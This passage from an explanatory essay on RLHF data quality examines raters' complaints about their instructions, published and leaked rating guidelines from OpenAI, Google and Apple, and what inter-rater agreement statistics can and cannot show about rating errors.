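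Professional image annotators gave a similar answer in a survey with no union involved. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) surveyed 363 annotators at five companies and kept 298 responses after removing noisy ones. The annotators named labelling instructions as the main cause of problems in their daily work, ahead of poor concentration and poor input data. Most wanted their clients to spend more time and resources on writing instructions. The researchers were already arguing for better instructions, which may have influenced their questions, and marking up an image is different work from judging a chatbot's answer. Still, the survey is some evidence that complaints about instructions are not just a by-product of a pay dispute.

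*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) examined the instructions themselves for about 55 language tasks on MTurk and found problems in 15 of them, or 27%. The instructions were incomplete in twelve tasks, unrelated in two and vague in one. None were completely unclear. Most workers can truthfully report bad instructions even when most instructions are adequate, because workers do many tasks. Someone who took ten tasks at random from a pool in which 27% were faulty would have a 96% chance of encountering at least one faulty task.

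Some projects seem to avoid the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that grade other models' answers, includes a satisfaction survey of its human annotators. All 11 who responded agreed that the instructions were clear, ten of them strongly, and eight agreed that the pay was fair. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were few, chose to take part, and were answering the people who hired them.

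*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) reports a much larger survey, but its published results don't show how common these complaints are. Oxford Economics emailed a randomly selected set of American workers on Outlier in October 2025 and analysed 914 responses. Random invitations are an advantage over posts on social media, but the report gives no response rate, so the people who replied may still be unusual. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, paid for the study and was consulted on the questions. The published results cover income, flexibility, skills and career hopes, but include no figures on whether instructions were clear, time limits were long enough or training was adequate.

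When asked what skills the work requires, 88% of respondents chose the ability to follow complex guidelines or instructions. Some mentioned dealing with "ambiguous instructions" and reading between the lines in their written comments. Oxford Economics presents these as abilities that help people thrive in the role, but the comments could also point to faults in the guidelines. It does not report how many people made such comments.

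Respondents to the two American surveys also depended on the work to different degrees. More than half of the Outlier respondents spent under 20 hours a week on it, and 23% had a full-time job elsewhere. In the union survey, the median was 29 paid hours, and 45% had no other job. Someone who works a few hours in the evening can accept an unpaid overrun more easily than someone who needs the money for rent, so the results of either survey may not hold for the other group.

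Surveys in Kenya have concentrated on pay and welfare. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers there about their working conditions, exposure to graphic content and links to large technology companies. In a survey of 57 workers for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), six in ten called their work mentally exhausting, and some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Exhaustion could well make judgements worse, but the survey did not test that. It took place during mass layoffs, after Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi firm Sama, and WageIndicator acknowledges that this may have made more people worry about their future.

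### Why reported difficulty is not measured error

Raters who say that an AET is too short for accurate work are estimating their own accuracy, usually without an answer key. They may be right, but the raters who complain are not necessarily the ones who make mistakes. For example, two raters might each have five minutes to check an answer that needs ten. One takes ten minutes, gets it right, is paid for only five, and reports that the AET is too short. The other skims the answer, misses an error and reports that the AET is fine. If all raters behaved like these two, the complaints in a survey would come from the accurate raters.

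The opposite pattern, in which struggling raters complain more and also make more errors, is just as possible. Researchers cannot tell the two patterns apart from a survey alone. Surveys, like interviews, also miss biases that raters do not notice.

People can also be wrong about plain facts. Huang and colleagues cite Whiting and colleagues (2019), who found that crowdworkers tend to overestimate their working time by 38%. Raters with a timer on the screen should be more accurate, but if a survey asks them months later, they have to rely on memory. In the MTurk survey, 70% said they earned more on the platform than they could elsewhere, although Hara and colleagues (2018) had put the median MTurk wage at $1.77 an hour. Either the respondents were unusually successful or many of their answers were wrong.

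Some workers deliberately give false answers in surveys. Of the MTurk workers, 52% admitted that they lie when asked their age, mostly to protect their privacy, and the researchers discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. AWU-CWA and TechEquity posted their survey on social media but describe no similar screening. Workers have less reason to lie about their training than about their age, but spam would distort the answers to both questions.

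None of these surveys compares raters' answers with the accuracy of their ratings. A vendor could do so using each rater's scores on check tasks, or a careful second judgement of the items that rater had judged. Vendors already hold the timing records and the scores. If raters who called the AET too short also made more errors on the tasks with the tightest limits, that would support their complaint.

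*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same gap. It considers whether strain and fatigue could shift raters' preferences, and notes that most of the evidence on harmful conditions comes from content moderation and related work. Direct evidence about preference comparisons remains limited, and the paper calls for audits that examine raters' conditions alongside their labels. By contrast, the annotators' complaints in the biomedical survey led its researchers to run an experiment in which they varied the instructions and measured the quality of the resulting labels.

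## What the written instructions say

Raters complain that their instructions are vague, and in a few cases readers can compare the complaint with the text. OpenAI and Google have published some of their instructions, and journalists have obtained leaked Google and Apple instructions. These documents are better evidence of what a company told its raters than anyone's memory. They don't show how raters applied the rules or what managers added in meetings, and much of what is public about the leaked documents comes from journalists' summaries.

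### OpenAI's three criteria

OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluation of InstructGPT are short and fairly clear. Raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI explained each word mainly through examples. A helpful answer allows for readers in other countries, so "football" shouldn't mean American football. A truthful answer corrects a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she didn't, rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

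Raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, with one exception. They could put helpfulness first if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not "high stakes", such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful but wrong in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt a user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was.

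This settles many cases, but OpenAI didn't define "much" or "slightly", so two raters can agree that one answer is more helpful and less truthful than another but disagree about whether the exception applies. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI ended the instructions by advising raters to use their best judgement.

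Some of the difficulty came from unclear prompts. Raters labelled about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous, and they couldn't use rules for comparing answers to determine what the writer of an unclear prompt meant. OpenAI counted asking for clarification as helpful when a prompt was too confusing, but raters had to decide when that was the case.

OpenAI amended the instructions during the project, both to fix confusing or inconsistent parts and because it came to understand better what it wanted to measure. It also changed the set of labels, so raters did not apply every label to every prompt.

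### Google's public search guidelines

Google used to keep its guidelines for the people who rate its search results confidential, but began publishing them after repeated leaks (Search Engine Roundtable, *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked*, 2025). They shrank from 175 pages in 2020 to 167 in 2022 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th*, 2022), then grew to 181 by January 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, 2025).

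The revisions illustrate how many cases a general rule can miss. In November 2023, Google (2023) simplified the definitions on its "Needs Met" scale, which raters use to record how well a result serves the person searching. It also removed outdated examples and added advice on forum pages and short videos. The January 2025 edition has more guidance on less likely meanings of a query. Someone who searches for "mercury" probably wants the planet or the metal but may want the Roman god, so a rater needs to know how much credit to give a page about the god.

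Google said that the 2023 revision involved no major shift and called the September 2025 revision minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The 2025 revision changed the definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where inaccurate information could seriously harm people. Even a change that the company considers minor may alter a rater's verdict. Google lists its changes in a log inside the document. A similar log would help raters such as Victoria's colleagues, who worried about missing an update.

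### The Bard documents

In 2023, Google's contractors shared with Bloomberg a different set of instructions, for rating answers from Bard. Alba (2023) reported in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They judged its helpfulness using six-point guidelines that covered, among other things, how specific, up to date and coherent it was.

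Google also told raters to make sure that answers did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". They were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, but did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". The two instructions are compatible if raters only have to catch obvious errors. But an error that takes ten minutes to find can still mislead a user, and a rater who suspects one has to decide whether to keep looking.

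One example in the guidelines narrows the rule. In an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?", the model dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google told raters that this was wrong but "minor in the context of answering the question". This guidance is useful for a wrong date in a short biography, but less so for a wrong number in an answer about lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug whose dosage is the subject of another example in the same documents.

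Popular Science describes a task that gave raters a better basis for their judgements, because they received an answer together with selected sentences and their sources. Google warned them that such sentences often misrepresented the source or added something that was not in it. A rater can check for this by comparing each sentence with its source, although three minutes may not be enough if the source is long.

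Google told Bloomberg that workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. If so, it was reasonable not to ask them for a rigorous fact-check, but they needed to know which quality they were rating. The contractors said they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. Google also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of the ways it improves accuracy. Under RLHF, ratings affect a model indirectly, through the reward model, so they could have a large influence even if Google's statement is true.

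Google said that its suppliers, as the employers, decide workers' hours and tasks, which leaves it unclear who set the three-minute deadline.

Under Google's late-2024 rule on specialised answers, raters judge the parts they understand. This could be sensible if Google wanted a lay reader's opinion of how clear the answer was. But raters would also need to know what overall score to give a well-written answer containing chemistry they can't follow. They might score only the writing and give a wrong answer a high mark, or mark down a correct answer to be safe. Google could avoid both problems by recording which parts each rater had judged.

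### Apple's 170 pages

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a 170-page set of guidelines, dated 27 January 2025, for rating a digital assistant's answers. An anonymous source supplied the guidelines, and Apple had not responded to the site's request for comment. Raters first assess the user's request, then score each answer on six qualities (following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction) and finally compare the answers with each other.

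Apple's instructions include specific rules that raters could not guess from the ordinary meanings of words such as "truthful" and "harmful". An answer still counts as fully following the user's instructions if its length is within about 5% of the requested word count. If the user has supplied a passage to work from, an answer that adds an accurate fact from outside the passage is "not truthful". Apple's categories of harmful content include material about its own brand, products and people.

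The rating tool enforces some of the rules. It will not accept "highly satisfying" as an overall score if the rater has marked the answer as less than fully truthful or even slightly harmful. This keeps a rater's scores consistent with one another, but it does not detect the mistake when a rater overlooks a false claim and marks the answer truthful.

Apple told raters that truthful and safe answers should always outrank misleading or harmful ones. Search Engine Land also writes, in its summary of Apple's instructions, that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. Raters can follow both pieces of advice if both answers are true, but not if the emotionally aware one contains a small mistake. This conflict may come from the summary rather than from Apple's own wording.

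Apple suggested that raters decide close calls by imagining they had made the request and asking which answer they would rather receive. OpenAI used nearly the same question. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) for search instead require raters to represent the people in their locale. A rater who likes long explanations could favour them under Apple's question, but under Google's rule she should set that preference aside if most people in her locale prefer short ones.

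Apple's guidelines changed quickly too. Version 3.1 came out on 23 September 2024, version 3.2 seven weeks later and version 3.3 eleven weeks after that. Politico then reported that Apple had changed its guidance on vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump's election, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Apple and its vendor Transperfect denied any policy change but, AppleInsider notes, did not deny updating the guidelines regularly.

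According to Particle News, which aggregates other outlets' reporting, Transperfect counted more than 70 routine updates in a year, or about one every five days. The figure is second-hand and may cover several documents and include many trivial corrections. But if only a tenth of the updates changed how to judge an answer, raters had something to relearn about every seven weeks.

### Two careful raters and one rule

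A rule can fail even when everyone is careful, as in this invented example. A client tells raters, "Choose the more helpful answer, but never one that contains misleading information." The prompt asks how to soft-boil an egg. Answer A recommends six minutes in boiling water, explains how to keep the shell from cracking and how to peel the egg, and adds that water boils at 90°C at sea level. Answer B reads, in full, "Boil it for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap."

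Amira looks up the boiling point and finds that it should be 100°C. She decides that the mistake is false but not misleading, because cooks watch for bubbles and don't use a thermometer, and she chooses A. Ben finds the same mistake but chooses B, because readers will come away believing something false, which is what "misleading" means to him. Both raters checked the fact and followed the rule, so more time or more knowledge of physics would not make them agree.

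If the client defined "misleading" as likely to make the user do the wrong thing, both raters would probably choose A. If the client defined it as containing any false statement, both would choose B. Either definition would produce agreement, but the model would learn different things from each. The first definition also leaves some room for dispute, because a cook who did use a thermometer would put the egg in too early.

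Other faults in the guidelines could make the raters disagree in the same way. If the client had asked for helpful and truthful answers without ranking the two qualities, Amira could have put helpfulness first while Ben put truthfulness first. If the client had ranked them but not mentioned harmless errors, each rater would have had to guess whether the ranking applied to them.

Suppose the client collects many judgements on this pair and 70% of raters read the rule as Amira does. On the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that best fit these choices differ by

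$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

This number reflects how many raters share Amira's understanding of one word, but the reward model treats it as a measure of how much better A is.

### Why clients write vague rules

Many people who commission data work have had little training in writing tasks. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people in the United States who had posted tasks on crowdwork platforms, mostly MTurk. Seventeen had learned from colleagues or collaborators, 15 from articles and code they found through search engines, and nine from YouTube tutorials. Seven had used no instruction and had simply explored the platform. Only three had received direct support from the company that ran the platform. Some gave more than one answer.

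Few of these researchers tested their tasks on workers. Among those who explained how they estimated the time a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine timed members of their own laboratory and three ran a formal pilot. Laboratory colleagues are poor testers of instructions because they often know what the project is for. Someone who has heard the egg project discussed for weeks will probably understand "misleading" as the person who wrote the instructions does, and will finish sooner than a stranger who has to work out what it means.

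When the results were poor, the people interviewed tended to blame "bad actors" among the workers. Some treated the majority's label as correct and rejected work that differed from it, while others checked the work against their own answers. In the egg example, if most raters read the rule as Amira does, a client who went by the majority would reject Ben's work. The client would then have consistent labels but would never find out that the rule could be read in two ways.

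These findings apply better to small projects than to Apple or Google. Rothschild and colleagues mostly interviewed people working on research projects, and don't present them as typical of everyone who commissions such work. A company that writes 170 pages of guidelines has obviously thought about the task. Still, 14 of the 52 interviewees were working on commercial products, and some of the tasks involved rating chatbots or generated text.

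In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers from universities and companies about how they warn workers of disturbing content, and found a similar lack of shared standards. Designers relied on their own assumptions about what would cause harm, and responsibility was spread across individuals, platforms and institutions with no clear owner. Warnings differ from scoring rules, but task designers also shape the instructions and may well improvise those too.

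Large developers may also not know what they want until they have seen some data, a difficulty that Dzieza's industry sources mentioned too. A vague rule in an early version of the instructions may reflect the developer's own uncertainty about its aim.

Instructions can stay vague if raters have no way to ask about them. Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through Appen, told Alba that workers could reach Google only through a comments box on each task. The box is adequate for reporting a broken link, but a rater who wants to know what "misleading" means needs an answer before the deadline.

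### Exact rules or room for judgement

A client with hundreds of raters who never meet has good reason to write exact rules. Under Apple's 5% tolerance, any two raters who count correctly will reach the same verdict on length. Exact rules also give raters some protection. The former Outlier worker whose reviewer knew less about business would have had a stronger case citing a written rule than citing general advice to use good judgement.

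The main drawback of detailed instructions is their length. At two minutes a page, Apple's guidelines would take nearly six hours to read, and some vendors don't pay for training. A rater with three minutes per task, like some of those on Bard, would have to know such a document almost by heart. Guidelines don't include results, so experiments that vary the instructions are needed to test whether the extra pages make ratings more accurate.

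Exact rules can also turn scattered errors into a systematic one. Suppose the egg client tells raters to reject any answer that contains a false statement. Every rater now chooses B. If users would prefer A, all the raters are wrong, whereas under the vaguer rule 70% would have chosen A and the majority would have been right. A client who judges guidelines by how well raters agree could therefore mistake the worse rule for an improvement.

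Instructions that leave room for judgement work better when raters know the purpose of the task and can ask questions. OpenAI could reasonably tell its InstructGPT contractors to use their best judgement because it had screened them and gave them feedback. At Mercor, Chris asked for guidance and was told to use his best judgement instead.

Exact rules suit word counts, formats and faithfulness to a supplied passage, because the client can say in advance what counts as correct. For tone and tact, where this is harder, a client may do better to rank the criteria, give examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, and collect several opinions. Raters also need a way to report that the rules don't decide a case. Apple and OpenAI both allowed ties, but a tie looks the same in the data whether the two answers are equally good or the rule is unclear. The client could distinguish these cases by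 asking raters for a short written reason, if the allotted time (AET) is long enough to write one.

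## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

When guidelines leave a case open, two careful raters can choose different answers, as Amira and Ben did with the boiled egg. Raters can also disagree because one of them is careless. Developers rarely know which has happened, but they can measure the agreement rate, the share of items on which raters give the same judgement. Unless the conditions raters describe caused the disagreement, a low rate doesn't confirm that raters can't judge well under those conditions.

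### What 63% agreement means

Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement rate, *P*<sub>o</sub>, with the rate expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. With two equally common options, both raters pick the first by chance a quarter of the time and both pick the second another quarter, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. If they agree on 63% of items, then

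$$\kappa = \frac{0.63 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.26$$

The raters have covered about a quarter of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

With some strong assumptions, the same figure gives an estimate of accuracy. Suppose every item has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability *p*, independently of the other. With only two options, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

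$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

$$2p^2 - 2p + 0.37 = 0$$

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.26}}{2} \approx 0.755$$

Each rater would be right about 75.5% of the time. (The equation's other solution, 24.5%, describes raters who are usually wrong.) The number under the root is kappa, because under these assumptions kappa equals (2*p* − 1)².

In practice, some items are harder than others. If both raters get the same 26% of items right and guess between two answers on the rest, they still agree on 63% of items, but each is right on only 63%. Raters also differ in skill. A perfect rater and one who is right on 63% of items would also agree on 63%.

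The least realistic assumption about raters who work under the same deadline is that their errors are independent. If two raters always choose the longer answer, their kappa is 1, no matter how often that answer is worse. Some preference comparisons also have no right answer.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item belongs in one category. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should use a remembered preference, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero because their acceptance rates would produce the same agreement by chance. Preference comparisons usually don't have this problem because the better answer is about as likely to appear first as second.

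### Published agreement rates

Comparisons between old and new agreement rates need to account for the number of options raters had. In an early RLHF experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with raters from Scale AI 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, these were choices among four texts, so chance would give 25%. If the four options were equally common, the kappas between researchers and raters are about 0.17 for sentiment and 0.28 for summaries, and the kappa among the researchers is about 0.47.

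For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave raters detailed instructions, feedback and an open channel to the researchers. On a subset of two-way comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, a kappa of about 0.54, compared with 0.28 for summaries a year earlier. Better support for raters may have contributed to the rise, but the format also changed, and the 2020 figure leaves out comparisons where either person had no preference. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, no more often than they agreed with the raters, which suggests that the remaining disagreement came more from the task than from the raters.

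Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that helped to evaluate the model agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, even though its members had not taken OpenAI's screening test.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time, on about 320 samples. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right 75.5% of the time. Anthropic called the agreement poor, but it had largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had not selected them for agreement. It also didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links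 that did not work.

Recent datasets cover longer and more specialised answers. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data in several languages, includes a check of 300 samples by human annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) includes a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, which is about 67 pairs and gives a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

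| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Kappa, if both options are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate evaluation group with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
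| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | Nearly 80% | Nearly 0.60 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators with each other | About 80% | About 0.60 |

The newer rates are not clearly better than those from 2020 and 2022, but the tasks differ too much to rank the raters or their working conditions from the table. Agreement varies by subject even within one dataset. The experts who compared research reports had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts.

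The team behind the research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these experts' choices. By the formula above, the limit would be 82.7%. Two experts who are each right 82.7% of the time agree with each other on 71.4% of pairs, but a perfect model would agree with either of them whenever that expert is right.

### How filtering raises agreement

Some datasets have much higher agreement because their makers discard ratings that don't match. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American raters from Scale AI scored answers for Nvidia on five qualities. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a large difference between two scores more heavily than a small one. For helpfulness, kappa began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after improvements to the process and reached 0.791 after a final round of filtering.

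Nvidia and Scale made their guidelines clearer, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. But they also collected up to five ratings per item and kept only the three that agreed most, and Scale removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. In total, they excluded about half of the ratings. The figures don't show how much of the rise in agreement came from clearer guidelines and how much from dropping ratings that disagreed.

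Filtering can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will choose the same one, and keeping only three matching ratings produces perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 was smaller because its scale had five points and most items had only three ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used similar filtering and reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, which its team attributes to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

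In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for items left out of the published dataset, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This may not be directly comparable with the earlier figure of 0.791, because they measured agreement on which of two answers was preferred, not on scores for single answers. For MultiPref, another preference dataset, with four raters per pair, they found 0.268.

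Developers can also train raters to agree before measuring agreement. Annotators for *Reward Lightning* (2026), who compared generated videos, repeated calibration rounds until their agreement stopped changing. They then reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 pairs. Calibration may teach raters to notice real faults, but they can also all pick up the same habit from it.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

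Asking raters to judge the same item twice helps to separate taste from error. A rater with a firm preference should repeat it, even if it is unusual. If the raters in the 63% example disagreed only because of firm tastes, each would give the same answer both times in nearly every case. If they were equally accurate and made only independent random errors, each would repeat their own answer about 63% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with other raters.

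In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two existing datasets to check whether the same person gave similar items similar scores. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on scales of roughly 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms were inconsistent.

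The PRISM rate is uncertain. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% for 43,933 pairs, using the same thresholds for similarity and score difference. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main count, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

The clearest evidence that raters disagree with themselves is 44 cases in which someone scored the same prompt and answer, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three different scores: 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference, and 14 to preferences that raters made up on the spot, depending on what they noticed.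 In four cases, the rater seemed confused or inattentive, such as one who gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt. These are the researchers' interpretations, and the greeting scores could equally come from someone who moved the slider without thinking.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers checked consistency using three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent but that were worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% for one pair to 24% for a pair about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The average score also fell from 79.6 for the first to 64.7 for the second, so the change in wording seems to have lowered scores overall as well as making them less consistent. But the two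 prompts were not exact paraphrases. The first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power, and some raters may have thought the first sounded more like sabotage.

### The prompts whose harm label changed

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final label. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores to get an inconsistency ratio. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores varied about as much within a theme as they did across randomly grouped prompts.

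People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than people above it. According to the paper, removing the highly inconsistent people flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five people at a time and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. "Highly inconsistent" therefore seems to refer to the less consistent half of the raters.

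This shows that a harm label can depend on which raters the developer keeps. It doesn't show that the original label was wrong, because there is no independent record of which prompts were harmful. The inconsistency ratio may also count good judgement as inconsistency. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from dangerous ones will give more varied scores within that theme than someone who marks them all as harmful. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

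### Why disagreement is not the same as error

When raters disagree because some are careless, those raters need more time or more reason to take care, and when the question is unclear, it needs rewriting. Disagreement that reflects real differences in taste or values needs no correction, but the developer still has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

Agreement rates alone can't show whether raters disagree because of mistakes or differences in taste, even when several people judge each item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone made independent errors at the same rate, agreement would rise to about 78%, which is close to the actual result. But the result would fit equally well if nobody made mistakes and about 83% of people preferred the same summary in each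 pair, because a majority of three outvotes a minority taste just as it outvotes an error.

How often raters agree depends partly on what they are asked. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone. When they gave a single overall preference, they agreed on only 61.7%, presumably because each worker had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

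Better instructions had a similar effect for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge answers about images. After its team improved the instructions, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. That corresponds to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to about 83%. Practice may also have helped, if the same annotators used both versions of the instructions.

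Zhang and colleagues made the fullest study of real differences between raters. They selected pairs of answers on which raters made opposite choices, leaving out those where every rater had only a slight preference or none. The selected pairs made up 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

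Length was the most common cause of disagreement, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. One prompt, for example, asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Some raters also disagreed about whether or how a model should refuse a request. Only 14% and 24% of pairs involved errors in the answers, which one rater might have missed or taken less seriously than another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater error.

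This is good evidence that developers shouldn't treat every minority choice as a mistake. It is weaker evidence that the raters were careful, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers rather than asking the raters. A rater with plenty of time may prefer a 356-word answer because it is thorough, but one with two minutes left may choose it because it looks thorough, and the study would count both as disagreements about length. Time pressure is most likely to matter directly in the pairs with factual errors, because a rater may need to look something up to find the error.

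Whether low agreement is a fault also depends on what the developer wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who apply the developer's judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about something, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Agreement is a reasonable test if the developer wants its own judgement reproduced or wants to know whether a claim is true. But if it wants to know what the public thinks, or wants the public to decide, some disagreement among raters reflects disagreement among the public, and removing dissenters would distort the result.

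In Coyne's interpretation, OpenAI used InstructGPT's raters to apply its own judgement, so it made sense to select people who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were meant to provide independent evidence about helpfulness and harm. If so, the 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers isn't necessarily the workers' fault, though it is still worrying for questions with a factual answer.

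Coyne adds that instructions often leave raters unsure what their role is. A rater told to check that an answer is "harmless" may apply company policy, her own values or what she takes to be the community's. He suggests that this partly explains the low agreement in many datasets, which is plausible, but he does not test it. Giving raters the same item twice would not test it either, because a rater who always applies her own reading of "harmless" will agree with herself, just as a rater with a firm preference would.

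### Working conditions are missing from the figures

None of these datasets appears to report agreement separately for raters with different time limits, pay or training, though a few of their makers comment on working conditions. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, where workers were paid per task and worked much faster. About 80% of its data came from MTurk. Its 63% agreement figure is an average over its crowdworkers, so we can't tell from it whether hourly pay improved agreement.

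*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants respect users' control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers score 900 answers. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.320. OpenAI's model o3 agreed better with the workers' average, at 0.583. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to agree with o3. They suggested that workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each task, which would match what raters say about their own work.

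Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, education, politics, personality and similar traits predicted which PluriHarms raters would be inconsistent. These traits explained very little. The predictors did not include pay or the time raters had for each item, so the result does not show whether working conditions matter. The researchers recommend realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise careful thought, and suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

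*HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closest to comparing workplaces. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and another vendor, Translated, supplied the raters for questions in other languages. Scale's raters mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". The HelpSteer3 team suggests that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. But the multilingual prompts came from an older collection and may have been easier, which could have made the answers more alike.

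## Experiments on time, instructions and training

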